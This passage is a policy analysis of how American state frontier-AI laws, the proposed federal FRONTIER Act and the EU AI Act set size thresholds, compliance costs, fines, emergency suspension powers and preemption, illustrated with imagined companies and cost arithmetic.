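A permanent audit team that costs $5 million a year is a small expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a company that has just paid for its first frontier model. All four American measures therefore tie their heavier duties to company size. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill's lowest tier covers more companies than that, and larger companies can pass some of their costs on to firms the law doesn't cover.

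### Where the lines fall

Whether a company has any duties depends on the computing threshold, and how many it has depends on its finances.

| Tier | Computing operations | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No minimum | No minimum |
| State laws: large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | No minimum |
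| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No minimum | No minimum |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | Over 10^25 | No minimum | No minimum |

The revenue tests include everything a company earns, even income unrelated to AI. The federal figures are three-year totals, so $50 million averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold. A company would check its totals on the first day of each month. Once the act had been in force for a year, a company that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, register and hire an auditor.

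The sponsors' June draft put its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill lowered the revenue line and added the spending test. The test ignores accounting treatment, so a company can't avoid it by recording a training run as a long-term investment. It counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, so a company spending just under $1 billion could cross the line by hiring more safety testers.

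Both tests include a company's affiliates, but the U.S. House of Representatives text defines affiliates as companies connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. That is probably a drafting error, but a large group could exploit it by training its models in a directly owned subsidiary with little revenue.

### The price of 10^26 operations

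Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so a developer might get 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from it. Reaching the American threshold would then take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. With 20,000 chips, the run would last about 145 days.

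At $2 an hour per chip, renting the chips would cost the developer about $140 million. Rents vary with demand and the length of the contract. At $1.50 an hour the total would be about $104 million, and at $3 about $208 million. The developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so a company that trains a frontier model from scratch has probably raised several hundred million dollars. Such a company isn't a small business in the ordinary sense, even if it is small compared with OpenAI.

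The price of reaching the threshold can fall without any change in the law. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but the threshold counts every operation equally. A developer that got twice as many useful operations from each hour of rented chip time would reach 10^26 operations for about $70 million. Even without that gain, reaching the EU's threshold costs $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

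### Five companies under both tests

The five imagined companies below show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Company | Finances | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, a leading laboratory | $20 billion annual revenue; $40 billion AI spending in 36 months | Large | Very large |
| Stillwater, a laboratory with nothing to sell yet | No revenue; $2 billion AI spending in 36 months | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
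| Brightloom, a growing model company | $200 million revenue and $1.5 billion AI spending in 36 months | Frontier developer | Large |
| Cartwell, a software company that trained one frontier model | $600 million annual revenue; $200 million AI spending in 36 months | Large | Frontier developer |
| Finch, a start-up that fine-tunes an open model above 10^26 | $3 million annual revenue; $2 million AI spending in 36 months | Probably no duties | Frontier developer or no duties, depending on how inherited computing counts |

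Stillwater falls into the gap that Daniel King found, because both tests exempt a company without revenue from the heavier duties. But the exemption would end soon after Stillwater began selling. If it earned $10 million a month, its total revenue would pass $50 million in the sixth month, and it would owe a framework and an audit about three months later. Those sales would come to $120 million a year, so the states would still treat it as a smaller developer.

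Brightloom avoids the states' heavier duties but would face them under the federal bill. Cartwell must register in New York and Illinois and pay for a yearly audit in Illinois, but the federal bill would put it in the lowest tier. The bill would therefore move costs from companies with large sales to companies that spend heavily on AI. This fits the risk better, because a company's research budget is a better guide to what it may build next than its income from products such as accounting software.

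### When a start-up fine-tunes an open model

An open model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download and change them. Suppose Finch downloads a model with 500 billion weights that took 1.05 × 10^26 operations to train. It fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of legal documents. At six operations per weight for each token, this takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^21 operations,

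which is one 35,000th of the original training. The chips would cost Finch about $4,200.

Whether this makes Finch a frontier developer under the federal bill depends on whose computing power counts. According to the bill, a model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

On a broad reading, the operations used to train the original model count toward Finch's total. Finch's new model then took slightly more than 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and because fine-tuning is a kind of training, Finch trained that model and is a frontier developer.

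On a narrow reading, only Finch's own computing counts. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and Finch used far less. The sentence about fine-tuning would then be meant to stop a company from splitting one large project into stages that each fall below the threshold.

California's definition supports the narrow reading more clearly, because it says the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The federal bill lacks this wording. A court might still read the federal bill narrowly, since the broad reading would regulate anybody with a few thousand dollars and an open model. That would be odd for a bill that Obernolte says focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (quoted in Ripon Advance).

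But the narrow reading weakens the bill's emergency power. An order from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model would also apply to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If Finch had downloaded the weights on its own and removed the safeguards, the Secretary might have no way to stop it unless Finch was itself a frontier developer.

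The European Commission set a threshold between these extremes. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Finch would need 3.5 × 10^25 operations to reach that threshold, more than 10,000 times what it used. The threshold protects almost every start-up, but it also exempts people who remove safeguards, because that takes very little computing. A rule aimed at dangerous modifications would also have to consider what the modification does.

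### What the lowest tier still owes

Developers in the lowest tier don't have to publish a framework, register, send quarterly summaries or hire an auditor. They must still:

- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model
- report critical safety incidents
- avoid the false statements that the relevant law forbids
- in California and Illinois, refrain from retaliating against protected whistleblowers.

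Developers can't avoid the state laws by moving elsewhere, because the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Stillwater's transparency report would contain little more than a product page does. On the broad reading, reporting could be more of a nuisance for Finch. If it sold separately fine-tuned models to 40 law firms, it might have to publish 40 nearly identical reports, unless the Under Secretary decided that such changes weren't substantial. A standard template would remove most of the extra work.

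Incident reporting is harder to plan for. Under the federal bill, the 72-hour reporting deadline would include weekends and holidays. The bill would require reports of stolen model weights but wouldn't require a small company to monitor its systems for theft. Monitoring would make the company more likely to discover an incident it had to report, but also more likely to stop a theft.

### Estimates of the cost

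Few published estimates cover the cost of these particular laws, and the largest figure in the debate is for state AI laws in general. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and Brightloom can't use it to work out what a safety framework would cost.

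The Department of Commerce made a more relevant estimate for the quarterly training reports it proposed in 2024. It expected the reports to take about 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, and expected at most 15 companies to have to report. Divided equally among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or $67,000 at $200 an hour. But the estimate covered only answering the department's questions, and a framework and an audit take more work.

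In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company making high-risk AI systems would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Like a safety framework, such a system assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for testing and record-keeping. But a frontier developer also needs expensive specialists who can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

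A rough budget for Brightloom might include five employees to write the framework, run the tests and deal with officials, and three outside auditors. At $500,000 each, the eight people would cost

8 × $500,000 = $4 million a year.

Brightloom spends an average of $500 million a year on AI, and compliance would cost $4 million, or 0.8 percent of that. The same $4 million would rent enough chips for about 3 percent of a training run at the threshold. Even if Northgate needed five times as much compliance work, the $20 million cost would be only 0.15 percent of its yearly AI spending.

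The cost of the rules would affect Cartwell most. Its AI spending averages $67 million a year, so a $4 million bill under the state laws would equal 6 percent of that. Although $4 million is less than 1 percent of Cartwell's revenue, the company might reasonably decide to stop training its own model and buy access to Northgate's, which would leave the market with one fewer developer.

These figures could be too high, because a careful developer would do some of the work even without a law. They could also be too low, because a small developer whose agents caused an incident like the Hugging Face attack might have to pay for a similar investigation, including about $400,000 of AI use.

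### Costs that reach other companies

A developer that must report incidents within 72 hours needs to hear about them quickly, so it may require its customers by contract to keep records and report strange behaviour within a day. Tam's *United States*, a guide from the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A five-person company that builds hospital software on Larkfield's model could end up with contractual duties that the law doesn't impose on it. It would have little power to negotiate, though it would benefit from knowing more about the model it was selling.

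The federal bill would make large frontier developers pay for the registration system but doesn't specify how to divide the cost. If the system cost $2 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, each would owe $200,000. Brightloom could easily afford that, but a fee based on revenue or spending would be fairer. The clause covers only registration, so it wouldn't make smaller companies pay for licensing IVOs.

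**Several states at once.** Cartwell would send quarterly summaries to three states, or 12 a year, and renew two registrations. Copying the same text costs almost nothing, but a lawyer has to check it against three statutes and watch for changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, said at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. But his examples came from online safety laws, which differ from each other much more than the three frontier laws do. The frontier laws also exempt most small businesses entirely.

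**A shortage of auditors.** *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, argues that a new laboratory could run out of money while waiting for one of a few licensed assessors. But only the very largest developers would need an IVO, as the newsletter acknowledges, so the worry is stronger for ordinary compliance audits. Brightloom would have to hire a compliance auditor by its deadline even if none were available, and would compete with Northgate for the same specialists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, would report yearly on shortages and barriers in the IVO market, but the bill doesn't require it to study compliance auditors.

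The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has also warned that rules on outside assessment could create "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A legislature could reduce that risk by letting a company postpone its audit if it can show that it looked for an auditor and found none. The European code of practice has a similar exception for outside evaluators.

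**Open models.** Start-ups such as Finch depend on other companies publishing their weights. None of the four American measures forbids this, and the developers' security duties cover only weights they have kept private. But the federal bill may create an awkward reporting duty for developers of open models, because it counts any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no harm. Suppose Brightloom publishes its weights under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards, and hundreds of people remove them anyway. Read literally, the bill might require Brightloom to report each case it learned about. Brightloom could avoid this by dropping the prohibition from its licence, but that would not improve safety. Congress could fix the problem by excluding changes to weights that a developer has deliberately published.

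Regulation has affected the supply of open models before. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a coming version of its Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, so it is weak evidence about the effects of safety rules, but it shows that a start-up can lose a model it relies on because of a law that does not apply to the start-up itself.

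### The experience of Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial regulation offers better evidence on how audit costs vary with size. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal financial controls every year. At larger companies, auditors must check those controls too.

In 2006, the GAO examined companies that had implemented the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's internal control requirements and found that audit fees did not shrink in proportion to company size. Companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by those worth more than $1 billion. An auditor has to learn how a business works before checking anything, and that takes time even when the business is small.

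Congress responded in 2010 by permanently exempting companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the auditor's check, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years before their checks began. The GAO reported in 2025 that companies losing an exemption paid a median of $219,000 more in audit fees, an increase of 13 percent.

Investors gave up some protection in return. The GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies corrected their published accounts more often than companies whose auditors checked their controls. Small companies may make more mistakes anyway, so the exemption may not have caused the whole difference.

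A grace period seems the most useful idea for AI. Ninety days is little time for Brightloom to write a framework and find an auditor, compared with the five years Congress gave newly listed companies. Legislators could require the framework and incident reports immediately but allow an extra year before the first audit. A long exemption would be harder to justify than in finance, because a small developer's model could kill people who never chose to deal with that developer.

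### Relief for small firms in Europe

The EU's AI Act makes compliance easier for small companies without exempting them from its main duties. The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual revenue or no more than €43 million in assets. Under the Act, such companies get:

- a simpler form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems
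- lower fees for outside conformity assessments
- priority access, normally free, to regulatory sandboxes, in which they can test a system under official supervision
- a lower ceiling on many fines.

The very smallest companies can also use a simpler quality management system. The proposal behind the July 2026 amendment would have extended several of these benefits to companies with up to 750 staff.

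Most of this helps companies that make high-risk systems. It would do less for Stillwater, which would have to meet all the duties on systemic risk if it offered a model in Europe that was trained with more than 10^25 operations, even though it had sold nothing before. European law would therefore cover Stillwater, which both American tests leave in the lowest tier. But a start-up with a $14 million training run could then face the same basic duties as Google, with only some allowance for its size.

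### How the lines will age

A threshold that covers a handful of companies today may cover many more later. Crowell & Moring report a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, without naming the analysts who made it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives a more detailed forecast of between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence.

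These are counts of models, and one company can train many. The revenue and spending tests would also keep most newcomers out of the heavier tiers. But if the cost of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $34 million after four years. Universities and ordinary software companies might then fall into the lowest tier with models no longer near the frontier.

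Better training methods create the opposite problem. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a 10^26 model with

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

Cheaper chips would push harmless models over the threshold, while better methods would let dangerous ones stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude the harmless models but not catch the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

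Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number. Such a threshold would automatically spare small developers as the largest training runs grew. But it would also stop covering older models that could still help someone make a weapon, and a developer might not know what the threshold was if its largest rival kept its computing power secret.

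The states rely on their legislatures to update the thresholds. California's yearly review can recommend a new definition, but only a new law can adopt it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary act by regulation, after a review at least every two years, but only to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of chips and training methods when setting them. If those advances had made a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary could publish that conclusion but could not bring the model's developer under the act.

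Trahan's revision of the bill might have been a chance to change this, but none of the changes that Lau and colleagues describe affects the size thresholds. They concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that build other models. Congress could let the Under Secretary also lower the computing threshold, while keeping the revenue and spending thresholds to protect small companies from the heavier duties. A start-up with a cheap but dangerous model would then have to file a transparency report and incident reports, and could be subject to an emergency order, but would not have to pay for an audit.

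## What happens when a developer is found wanting

A bad audit report does not by itself lead to a fine under any of the American measures. A government lawyer must first prove in court that the developer broke a particular duty. A company above the size thresholds will compare the cost of compliance with the cost of breaking the rules, and the fines in the state laws are tiny for a leading developer. The FRONTIER Act has larger fines and a much stronger power to order a developer to stop.

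### From an audit report to a lawsuit

Larkfield ran its biology test three weeks late. Suppose its Illinois auditor calls the delay a material deviation. Larkfield must publish the audit report, but nothing else happens automatically. The Attorney General can then sue, because the law requires Larkfield to follow its safety framework. The report would be useful evidence, but Larkfield could still dispute the finding, for example by arguing that its engineers weren't yet using the model "extensively" when the test was due.

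The auditor reports whether Larkfield "substantially" complied, but the law simply requires it to comply. Larkfield could therefore get a good report overall and still face a lawsuit over the late test. The Attorney General could read a bad report and decide a three-week delay wasn't worth suing over.

Other states could use the same report. California does not require an audit, but Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a large developer must "comply with" its own framework there too. California's Attorney General can read what Larkfield publishes for Illinois. If Larkfield used one framework for all three states, one late test could lead to three lawsuits.

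Under the FRONTIER Act, the redacted audit report would go to the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a test that was 21 days late could cost Larkfield up to $21 million. A court could also order the company to comply.

An unfavourable adequacy assessment would have less legal effect. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists the violations for which a very large developer can be fined, including failing to hire an IVO, denying it access and not responding to its report. The list doesn't include having inadequate safeguards or refusing to fix them. A developer could tell the IVO on time that it planned to do nothing, publish the IVO's criticism, and owe no fine. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill calls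 for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it doesn't make clear whether that phrase refers to developers or IVOs.

The bill also leaves unclear whether developers can be fined for frameworks that fall below the federal minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes a duty to meet those requirements, but the section of the bill that developers can be fined for violating doesn't mention them. A developer could therefore argue that it can't be penalized for a weak framework.

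The European Commission could fine a developer for inadequate safeguards, but it would have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

### How large the fines are

The table shows the most that Northgate, the imagined leading laboratory, could owe for one violation if its annual revenue had grown to $40 billion.

| Rules | Maximum fine | For Northgate | Share of yearly revenue | Who brings the case |
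|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | State attorney general |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | 0.0075% | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for a violation lasting a year | About 0.9% | U.S. attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in |
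| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 3% | European Commission, which imposes the fine itself |

Northgate would earn $3 million in about 40 minutes. If complying with the rules cost it $20 million a year, paying a single state fine would be cheaper. But a company that ignored the law altogether would probably commit many violations, and the fines could add up. Fortune (2026) wrote that the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation could expose OpenAI to "millions of dollars in fines", which would require a court to find more than one violation. California's law doesn't explain how to count violations.

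The California legislature chose this low limit deliberately. It cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Even $10 million would have been only 0.025 percent of Northgate's revenue. The fine also depends on how serious the violation is, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so the fine for a slightly late test would probably be much less than $1 million.

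The federal fines would be much harder on small companies. California's fines apply to large frontier developers, according to National Law Review, but the FRONTIER Act's would apply to frontier developers of every size. If the start-up Finch counted as a frontier developer, a single day's maximum fine would equal a third of its yearly revenue. Courts could impose less, but the bill doesn't require them to consider a company's size.

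Failing to register has its own federal fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Northgate could easily afford that.

In California, only the Attorney General can enforce the reporting and framework rules (McGuireWoods, 2025), though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation (Steptoe). Illinois also gives the public no right to sue under its act (Davis Wright Tremaine). People harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary law.

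The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, which could help if federal officials were slow or unwilling to act. But a state would normally have to notify the federal government before suing, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work in these steps:

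1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. It ends sooner if seven days pass after the hearing decision or if a final order replaces it.
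4. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that explains the facts and the reasons. The order lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

Suppose the Secretary served an order on Larkfield on March 1. Larkfield would have until March 11 to request a hearing and would have a decision by April 10. If it lost, a final order issued on April 15 could keep the model suspended until July 14, a total of 135 days.

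Larkfield generally could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington would hear a challenge to the final order quickly, but the suspension would continue unless the court paused it. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary", meaning that the Secretary had acted unreasonably. A judge who thought the model was probably safe might still have to uphold a reasonable order.

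The Secretary can order a whole model shut down or impose a narrower limit, such as forbidding only biology work or allowing use only with certain safeguards. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe a fix if one exists. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes.

Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Northgate's revenue averages about $110 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to switch off its most profitable model. But anyone who wilfully violated an order could also face up to 10 years in prison, and executives are unlikely to accept that risk to protect the company's sales.

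Much depends on how broadly "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could cover a danger that merely exists today as well as one that is about to cause harm, the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Suppose Larkfield's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster over the next year. A Secretary could argue that the risk is present and material, even though the disaster will probably never happen. A court might reject that argument because it would leave "imminent" with almost no meaning.

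### Whether the bill is still light-touch

By its supporters' definition, the bill is still light-touch, because it covers few companies and lets Larkfield release a model without asking anyone. It would also limit the government, since federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. No such timetable or hearing applied when the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June 2026.

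The opposite answer is also reasonable. None of the three state laws lets an official halt a model's development, and the federal power reaches models that nobody outside the company has used. If all of Northgate's revenue depended on one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it

$40 billion × 45/365 ≈ $4.9 billion,

about 13 times the $365 million fine for a violation lasting a year, before a court had considered whether the order was justified. The threat of an order could also give officials informal influence. A company might delay a release after a worried phone call from the Secretary's office, and the hearing and court review would never come into play.

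The label fits the bill's everyday duties better than it fits the whole bill. A developer that never received an order would mostly deal with documents and auditors, but every frontier developer would have to plan for a possible shutdown. Congress could make the label more accurate by defining "imminent" as likely to cause serious harm soon, though officials would then have less power over dangers that are severe but uncertain.

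### An office with little behind it

The power could also go unused because the government lacked the people to use it well. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the system. The bill creates that post in one sentence of its definitions but doesn't authorise a budget or special pay for technical experts, and the only fees it provides for must cover the cost of registration. By contrast, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have done much of this work, and let the center pay experts above the normal government scale.

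Within 180 days of enactment, the new office would have to:

- set minimum requirements for safety frameworks
- write the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs
- define which changes to models and frameworks are significant
- set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents
- set up another for reports on catastrophic risk.

For the first three, the agency would generally have to publish draft regulations and consider public comments. Six months would be a short time even for an established agency, and this one would also have to find offices and hire staff. A delay in the licensing rules would postpone the adequacy assessments too.

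If there were ten large developers, five of them very large, the office would receive at least 80 documents each year, not counting incident reports or unredacted frameworks. These would include 40 quarterly risk summaries, 10 audit reports, 10 registrations, 10 IVO reports and 10 responses to those reports. A small team could read them all, but judging whether an IVO's biology tests were sound would take specialists whom developers also want to hire.

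Good evidence would also be hard to obtain. The emergency section doesn't let the Secretary demand test results or access to a model. For very large developers, officials could request an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials. Brightloom wouldn't need an IVO, so officials might have only its own filings and a compliance audit. A Secretary who suspected a serious danger might hesitate to suspend a model worth billions of dollars on that evidence. A less careful Secretary might issue an order anyway, so a poorly staffed office could lead to bad orders as well as failures to issue necessary ones.

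Congress could still fund the office through its yearly spending laws even if the bill named no amount, and the Commerce Department could lend it staff from the existing center. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Enforcement so far

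As of early December 2026, no action seeking penalties under SB 53 appears to be public. California has instead used older, general laws. Its Attorney General opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed a lawsuit in November, about four months after the attack.

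The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, though it doesn't cite SB 53 on its first page. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53. The unfair competition law the state is using also lets it rely on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

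California may win more under the general laws than under SB 53. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, the Associated Press reported. Those profits could far exceed a $1 million fine. But the state would have to prove OpenAI's conduct was unfair, deceptive or a public nuisance, which is harder than proving that a company missed a filing deadline. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

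In the EU, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover for that alone. A fine for inadequate safeguards would probably take much longer, as the Commission's two-year case against X suggests.

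## State laws or one national law

A state, not the federal government, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials stronger powers over developers than any state has, but it would also stop states from making some rules of their own. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. A federal law sets a floor if it lets states add stricter rules and a ceiling if it doesn't.

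People who agree about audits can disagree sharply about whether one national law should replace state laws. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Suppose two of those supporters want Larkfield audited every year. One expects Congress to write a good law and keep it up to date, so she is happy for it to replace the Illinois audit. The other expects a weak law that Congress will neglect, so he wants Illinois to keep its audit as a backup.

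### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules, so the vote is weak evidence about whether senators would accept preemption in exchange for such rules. House Republican leaders later tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December 2025 after members of both parties objected.

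President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Under the order, he had the Justice Department set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

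The order produced little in court in its first year. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than frontier models. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies on notices, drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, before the task force existed. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

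In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. In a policy statement, an agency tells companies how it reads the law, but judges don't have to agree.

A White House letter with no legal force may have helped stop an AI safety bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "an unfixable bill", and it died there, Broadband Breakfast reported. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator from his own party and plans to reintroduce the bill.

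### The June 2026 draft

Only Congress could do directly what the executive order attempted through lawsuits and money. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have forbidden states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The words "continue in effect" would have extended the ban to laws that states had already passed.

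The draft defined development as what a developer does before release, including training a model and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. It would have let states keep their general laws, remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would displace the three state frontier laws, along with AB 2013 and parts of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI content. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said more cautiously that it "could" preempt the frontier laws. That caution was justified, because a court might have ended Larkfield's duty to have a safety framework but kept its duties to publish a transparency report and report incidents. Much of the framework concerns decisions before release, while the transparency report is due on release and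 many incidents would happen afterwards. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the preemption clause in court.

The ban also covered more models than the federal duties did. Suppose a company trained a small model on detailed virology experiments. The draft's safety rules would not have covered it, because they applied only above 10^26 operations, but states could not have regulated its development either.

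The ban and the federal disclosure and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor, so the federal audits might have lasted only two years.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later with narrower preemption. Its section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets.

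| State law | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Displaced, according to Trahan's office | Displaced on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Displaced | Probably spared |
| SB 942 (watermarking) | Partly displaced | Probably spared |
| General laws, such as consumer protection | Spared | Spared |
| Rules on how businesses and people use AI | Spared | Spared |
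| Laws protecting minors | Spared if general, or if they apply from release onwards | Spared |

Taken alone, the word "new" might suggest that section 9 blocks only laws passed after the federal act, and Illinois could argue that its audit therefore survives. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges give more weight to the words of a statute than to a summary. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the state laws it wants to displace.

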